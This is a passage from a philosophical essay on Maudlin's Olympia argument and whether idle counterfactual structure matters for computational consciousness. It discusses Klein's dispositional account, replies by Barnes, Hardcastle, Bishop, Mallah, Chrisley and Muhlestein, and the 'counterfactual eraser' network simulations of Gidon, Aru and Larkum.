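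In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) develop an interventionist condition of this kind and present it as in line with Klein's reply. Their example has two registers, x and y, and a stream of inputs. At each step, x takes y's old value, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of x's old value and the input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is x. If both registers start at 0 and the first three inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Resetting y to 0 after the first step changes the output to 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, so a single intervention changes two later outputs. A "trace player" that stores the outputs of one run can reproduce the original sequence, but altering one stored value changes only that value.

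Kanai and Ma then require that the parts supporting these counterfactuals be active in producing the system's present state. They mistakenly describe Olympia's armature as the idle part. In Maudlin's machine, the armature moves and the copies of Klara are idle. Once this is corrected, their condition excludes the copies and leaves the armature, which is something close to a trace player.

Their condition is also hard to apply to ordinary machines. If S has a separate mechanism for each table entry, its mechanism for q3 on full is as idle on τ as any copy of Klara. But S needs that mechanism, because Kanai and Ma require an implementation to match its program across the whole range of inputs and perturbations. Their example avoids the problem because both registers are in use at every step. Klein's episodic implementation also avoids it, because it does not require a match across the whole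 range.

### Maudlin's narrow reading of computationalism

Klein returned to the dispute in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* (2018), a chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of the Computational Mind*. He points out that Maudlin takes computationalism narrowly, as the claim that some Turing machine can be conscious. Klein's own definition is wider and requires only the right kind of computer.

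Klein also distinguishes Maudlin's argument from "exploding implementation" arguments, such as Putnam's argument about the rock, which claim that complex objects run every program. Maudlin assumes that suitable restrictions on counterfactuals block this conclusion, and argues that those restrictions cause problems for computational theories of consciousness. A computationalist who has answered Putnam therefore still has to respond to the Olympia argument.

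*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to digital consciousness, reports two further points from the chapter. The first is that a videotape of someone's life can go through the same sequence of states as the life without realizing a computation or a mind. The second is that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active, rather than by affecting neurons that would not have fired anyway. Klein notes that how inhaled anaesthetics work is still somewhat puzzling, especially since even xenon, a chemically inert gas, removes consciousness at high concentrations. The anaesthetic example favours the activity thesis, but not decisively, because an inhaled gas reaches silent neurons as well as active ones. Its effects therefore do not show what would happen if a drug disabled only the silent ones.

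The narrow reading leaves computationalists a possible reply, because the right kind of computer need not be a Turing machine. But changing the architecture does not by itself answer the Olympia argument. For any deterministic machine that works in discrete steps, an engineer could record one run, build a device to replay it, and attach idle copies of the original to take over if the input changes. A computationalist who prefers another architecture must still explain why the replay device lacks that architecture. Klein's appeal to the places where one can intervene provides one such explanation.

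## Other answers to Maudlin and later versions of his argument

Klein keeps the activity thesis and loosens the conditions for running a program. Two earlier critics focused instead on what Olympia does on τ, and other computationalists have been willing to give up the activity thesis. Opponents of computationalism have designed cases in which the computing machinery is active and the only idle part is a recording.

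### Does Olympia run the program?

Barnes (1991) denies in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* that Olympia computes. In his view, a system computes with an input only if the input is an active cause of what the system does. Klara meets this condition because the water works its gears through a float, but Olympia's armature travels under its own power. If the water causes none of its movements, Olympia is not running π on τ, and the sufficiency claim does not imply that it has a toothache.

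Barnes's argument depends largely on the word "active". The water at trough 1 holds up the float, which keeps a copy of Klara from interrupting the armature. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing an interruption causes what follows, and the argument requires that it does not.

Maudlin could also rebuild Olympia to satisfy Barnes. Suppose the armature halts at every trough and moves on only when the float presses a release. At troughs 1, 3 and 4 a raised float presses it, and at troughs 2 and 5 a float resting on the bottom does. A float in the wrong position starts the waiting copy instead. The contents of the tape now cause every step on τ, but the copies are as idle as before. Anyone who thinks a computation must implement the whole machine table must still say that jamming the copies ends it. Barnes can answer the machine Maudlin described, but he needs something like Klein's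 view of unused table entries to answer this one.

Valerie Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, objects that Maudlin's reasoning would rule out a computational account of multiplication. She imagines a machine in which the water level in each tank stands for a number and an empty tank stands for zero. By chance, every pair of numbers it receives includes a zero, so the machine only knocks out stoppers and drains tanks. To count as multiplying, and not just answering zero every time, it needs extra tanks and floats that could handle other pairs, though these never move. If idle parts cannot matter, the machine is not multiplying, which Hardcastle thinks is plainly wrong.

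Hardcastle argues that Maudlin confuses a program with a particular calculation. Multiplying two particular numbers depends only on what the machine is doing at the time, whereas running a multiplication program also depends on what it would do with other numbers. Similarly, she holds that having a particular experience depends on present activity, but being a conscious system also requires the capacity for other experiences. On her view, the armature by itself therefore has the experience, although it is not a conscious system. She also accepts that if the wind briefly blew the leaves in her backyard into a pattern that mimicked her brain state on waking, they would have a phenomenal state for that moment.

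This answer gives up the necessity claim, since the armature now has an experience without performing the nontrivial computation Maudlin requires. It also allows accidental mimics to have experiences, which is why Bartlett thinks computationalists need the input sensitivity requirement. Hardcastle is vague about what an experience depends on. She first identifies having a conscious state with producing the right output for an input, and then with neurons firing in the right order. The right output for τ is a row of five empty troughs, which a person could produce by emptying them with a bucket. Klein also separates the episode from the whole program, but he can exclude the leaves because they do not manifest the right dispositions.

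### Giving up the activity thesis

Chalmers had argued that counterfactuals stop rocks from running every program. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied with a case about two robots. The program of the first robot, R1, supposedly gives it an experience, say of a red square. If we fix the input in advance, R1 uses only one branch at each point where its program could branch. An engineer removes the unused branches one at a time, until the robot can do only what R1 does on this input. Bishop calls this robot R2. If counterfactuals matter, R1 has the experience and R2 does not, so the experience must have faded or suddenly vanished along the way, although the engineer never touched a part that was in use. Chalmers had used the same kind of gradual replacement, with silicon chips for neurons, to support computationalism.

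The engineer can make R2 in two ways, and Klein's account has different implications for each. If the engineer only removes parts, R2 resembles S′, and Klein can say that it has the same experience as R1. If the engineer also replaces each branching step with a fixed one, R2, like the armature, doesn't respond to its input, and Klein has no such reason to say that it has the experience.

Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, is prepared to accept that the experience fades. Suppose someone removes a brain piece by piece and, by extreme luck, the remaining part keeps receiving exactly the signals that the missing pieces would have sent. The remaining neurons fire as before, so the person can never notice or report a loss. But the last few neurons cannot support a whole mind, so the experience must have shrunk. Mallah adds that people rarely notice how little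 detail they see at the edge of their visual field. He admits that computationalists can then no longer use gradual replacement to argue for their view.

But Mallah's example removes working parts, and the activity thesis already allows experience to fade when activity does. Bishop's engineer can reach R2 by removing only idle parts. Mallah's example makes it easier to believe that an experience could fade without anyone noticing, but it gives no reason to think that the idle parts contributed to the experience. Mallah also points out that idle parts still obey the laws of physics, since the forces on a stationary gear cancel out and it would move if they did not. The same is true of Maudlin's strip of metal and of the floor under the machine.

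*Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (Chrisley 2006), a conference talk replying to Bishop, defends the appeal to counterfactuals. Bishop thinks that a computationalist who relies on them makes experience depend on something non-physical. Chrisley answers that causal explanation in physics routinely relies on counterfactuals, and that two systems with different counterfactual properties must also differ in some of their actual properties. R1 contains parts that R2 lacks, so a computationalist can say that only R1 has the experience and still be a physicalist.

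I think Chrisley is right about physicalism, but the activity thesis is a stronger claim. It requires a difference in what the two robots are doing, and a spare part in R1 does not make that difference. Muhlestein (2013), in *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, points out that two computers also differ physically if one has a slower clock or brighter lights, and no computationalist thinks that this affects their experiences. A defender of counterfactuals has to explain why only some physical differences matter.

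Chrisley also objects, much as Hardcastle did to Maudlin, that Bishop's argument would prevent computational states from explaining anything, even computation. Muhlestein replies to this type of objection with a parable in which some people believe that multiplying 6 by 7 produces both 42 and a wonderful phenomenon called LUE-ness. Replaying a recording of the calculation also gives 42, so getting the right answer does not settle whether LUE-ness occurred. The parable treats experience as something over and above the calculation, which many computationalists would deny. A simpler reply is that nobody has much reason to hold the activity thesis about multiplication, so we can let idle tanks help determine whether a machine multiplies, but it is harder to let them determine whether something hurts.

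Chrisley suggests how unused dispositions could affect an experience. He draws on a theory that what we see depends partly on how we expect our sensations to change as we move. He treats such an expectation as a disposition to produce the computational state that would correspond to the new sensation. Whether a robot sees a cup as round might then depend on what it would do if it walked around the cup, even if it stays put. If so, scientists will not find the correlates of experience by looking only at what is occurring in the brain at the time.

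This is the best positive case for giving up the activity thesis, though it covers only some dispositions. The strip of metal changes what Olympia would do on tapes that may be unrelated to anything it expects. A supporter of the thesis can also say that an expectation affects what we see only if it is already having some effect in the brain.

Bartlett supports the thesis with the Wada test, in which doctors inject a sedative into an artery supplying one side of the brain, disrupting that hemisphere for a few minutes while the other keeps working. The test connects changes in brain activity with changes in what patients can do and report. But sedation also removes the hemisphere's normal tendency to respond to signals, so the test does not separate activity from dispositions.

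Bartlett's other example is a car's brake line. Cutting it makes no difference to how the car is moving until the driver brakes, and idle parts of a brain may be equally irrelevant to what the person is experiencing. The comparison works if experience is like the car's speed, but not if it is like the car's safety, which is lost as soon as the line is cut. Bartlett admits that the evidence for the thesis is circumstantial.

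A direct test would have to change idle structure and nothing else. Researchers could record every neuron in someone's brain while the person looks at a green light, find the neurons that stay silent, disable only those, and show the light again. They would then check that everything else in the brain happened as before and ask what the person saw. But the person's answer is a product of brain activity, so if the activity is the same, the answer will be the same whatever the person experienced. A different answer would mean that the activity had changed somewhere and the test had failed to isolate idle structure. Asking later would not help, because the person's memory would depend on changes that the same activity had left in the brain. The evidence may therefore have to remain circumstantial.

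### A film projected onto the computer

Muhlestein's own case avoids a peculiarity of Olympia, whose active part is very simple. He imagines Woody, a computer emulation of a whole human brain. Experimenters give Woody the signals for the smell of roses and ask whether it is conscious and smells anything. It answers that it is conscious and smells a lovely rose. Woody takes its random numbers from a stored table, so a second run from the same starting point with the same input is identical to the first.

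Muhlestein then runs Woody on an enormous grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, which can carry out any computation if the grid is large enough. Each cell has a lamp, a logic unit, and detectors for light from its eight neighbours. Its lamp comes on if exactly three neighbours are lit, stays as it is if exactly two are lit, and otherwise goes off. The experimenters film the lamps during one run, reset the grid, and project the film onto it during an identical run. Some projected light scatters into neighbouring detectors, but this changes nothing because the film lights only cells that are lit anyway.

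With a different input, the film would cause errors. If it lit a cell that should be dark, a dark neighbour with two other lit cells around it would then have three, and would come on when it should stay off. Mistakes like this would soon ruin the computation. The projected Woody therefore fails the input sensitivity requirement, although every logic unit receives its usual signals and responds to them normally.

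The experimenters can restore input sensitivity by adding a device that turns off the projector if the input changes. They could even promise to turn it off themselves, in which case, Muhlestein remarks, "Woody is presumably conscious to the degree that we keep our promises". He thinks computationalists must either accept such results or drop the requirement and attribute experiences to far too many things. He prefers to reject computationalism.

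Klein's account offers another answer, since the cells manifest the same dispositions with or without the film, while a rock manifests none of them. The projected light complicates this answer. To keep the total brightness constant, Muhlestein suggests that a lamp could give four times the light its neighbours need when the projector is off and twice what they need when it is on, with the film supplying the rest. Each lamp is then still bright enough to trigger its neighbours' detectors by itself. But Muhlestein also considers varying the proportion of light from the lamps, and even switching cells off so that only the film signals to their neighbours. At some point the cells would be responding to a recording and not to one another, and a natural place to draw the line is where a lamp by itself becomes too dim for the detectors.

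### Replaying a network's own activity

A group of neuroscientists has since developed a case in which the recording adds nothing. In an earlier paper, *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum 2022), they updated Zuboff's story with modern laboratory techniques. They imagine recording all the action potentials in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button, then forcing the same neurons to fire in the same pattern. Next they block the connections between the neurons, and finally they remove the visual cortex. The replay continues throughout, and she still presses the button. Anyone who thinks that the firing alone causes her experience must then attribute that experience to scattered neurons. A supporter of the activity thesis can avoid this by counting the neurons' effects on one another as part of the activity.

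*Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) considers computation rather than activity, using a simulation of a small network. The network's "visual cortex" is a ring of five identical neurons, a to e, each of which receives signals from the three before it. Two input nodes, which stand for the relay between the eyes and the cortex, feed neurons a and b. Green light turns on both nodes, which makes all five neurons fire. Red light makes only b fire, and blue light makes only a fire.

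They recorded the voltage of every neuron under green light and replayed it in two ways. A feedforward replay overwrites the neurons' voltages regardless of what the neurons are doing. A feedback replay uses a voltage clamp, which compares each neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current to correct any difference. With no light, the clamp supplies the input that the nodes would have provided, and all five neurons fire. Under red light, *b* receives its normal input and the clamp supplies the input that *a* is missing. Under green light, the neurons already match the recording, so the clamp injects no current.

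In this last case the clamp leaves the neurons' activity and their effects on one another unchanged, but the neurons would have given their response to green even if the light had been red. Gidon and colleagues call the device a "counterfactual eraser". On the computationalist view they are testing, the subject sees green when the clamp is off, but has an altered experience or none when it is on, even though the clamp has nothing to correct. They find this paradoxical and conclude that it challenges the idea that consciousness arises from computation, in brains or in machines. They suggest that experience may depend instead on "natural counterfactuals", which belong to the brain's physical makeup and cannot be erased without changing the brain.

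The simulation shows that such a device is coherent, but it provides no new evidence about experience. The five neurons are a placeholder for whatever computation the reader thinks is conscious. The result also depends on the run being exactly repeatable. In living tissue, the clamp would have to cancel each neuron's new noise and put the recorded noise back, as Gidon and colleagues recognize, so it would almost always be intervening.

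Gidon and colleagues expect the clamp to reduce consciousness on integrated information theory too, because that theory ties consciousness to a system's possible causes and effects. They do not count this against the theory, since it is openly about what a system is, while functionalism is about what a system does. A computationalist who rejects the activity thesis could say something similar.

### Klein's account applied to the clamped network

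Klein's 2008 account predates these experiments but can be applied to them. Under green light, each neuron has a disposition to fire when it receives enough input, and manifests it whether the clamp is on or off. The clamp is like the foam around a glass. On this account, the network runs the same computation in both cases, and any experience that goes with the computation is also the same.

| Condition | What drives the five neurons | Same computation if every alternative matters? | Same computation if only manifested dispositions matter? |
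|---|---|---|---|
| Green light, clamp off | input nodes and one another | yes | yes |
| Green light, clamp on | input nodes and one another | no | yes |
| Red light, clamp on | one input node, the clamp and one another | no | yes, with the clamp supplying part of the input |
| Feedforward replay | the recording | no | no |

The result for red light is less surprising given that the clamp gives neuron a exactly the input it would have received under green light, and the other neurons respond as they normally would. In the feedforward replay, the neurons do not respond to one another at all, so the replay is much like Zuboff's cartridges.

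Mallah reaches the same conclusion in a different way. He describes a computer in a "straightjacket", with an external monitor that would correct any departure from a fixed sequence but never has to. He excludes the monitor from the computer and treats what it does as a fixed series of inputs, which have no effect in this run. The rest is an ordinary computer running its program. Gidon and colleagues argue that the clamp belongs to the machine, because a different input would reveal that the machine can no longer reach some of its states. That may be true of the network and clamp together, but it does not prevent the network by itself from running the original computation, since a system can contain a smaller one that runs its own program.

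The same move works for Maudlin's strip of metal. If we exclude the strip, the rest of Olympia has all the dispositions it had before, and even someone who requires the whole table can say it still runs π. The move does not help with the rusted chains, because they are part of the machine. Klein's account covers both cases.

Gidon and colleagues compare the clamp with a device in a 1969 thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt. The device would force a man named Jones to commit an immoral act if he changed his mind, but Jones commits the act on his own. Frankfurt holds him responsible because he acted voluntarily, even though he could not have done otherwise. Gidon and colleagues ask whether a functionalist can agree if the eraser has diminished Jones's consciousness. On Klein's account the question does not arise, because an eraser that never intervenes leaves Jones's experience unchanged.

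Klein's 2015 view, which identifies a machine's architecture by where one can intervene, is harder to apply. If someone tried to stop neuron a from firing without holding the clamp's current at zero, the clamp would normally make it fire anyway. The intervention would then have no effect on the rest of the network, which would look like a replay device. A proper intervention would hold the current at zero, and stopping a would then reduce the input to c, just as it would without the clamp. By contrast, if we leave Muhlestein's film alone and switch off a lamp that it also lights, the neighbours still detect enough light and nothing changes. The 2015 view may therefore imply that the film alters Woody's architecture, whereas a clamp at rest does not alter the network's. This need not conflict with the activity thesis, since the film is shining on the grid and the clamp is injecting nothing.

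These verdicts rely on Klein's general account of implementation, which some philosophers consider too permissive. Dung and Kersten (2024), in *Implementing artificial consciousness*, class it as a version of the view that computing consists in having the right causal structure. They object that weather and respiratory systems could count as computing on such views. They prefer a mechanistic account, on which a computer must be a mechanism with the function of computing. This would exclude the weather, but it might not help with Maudlin's problem. A jammed copy of Klara could still have the function of computing because its builder made it for that purpose, and the builder's purpose, like the strip of metal, is not part of Olympia's present activity.
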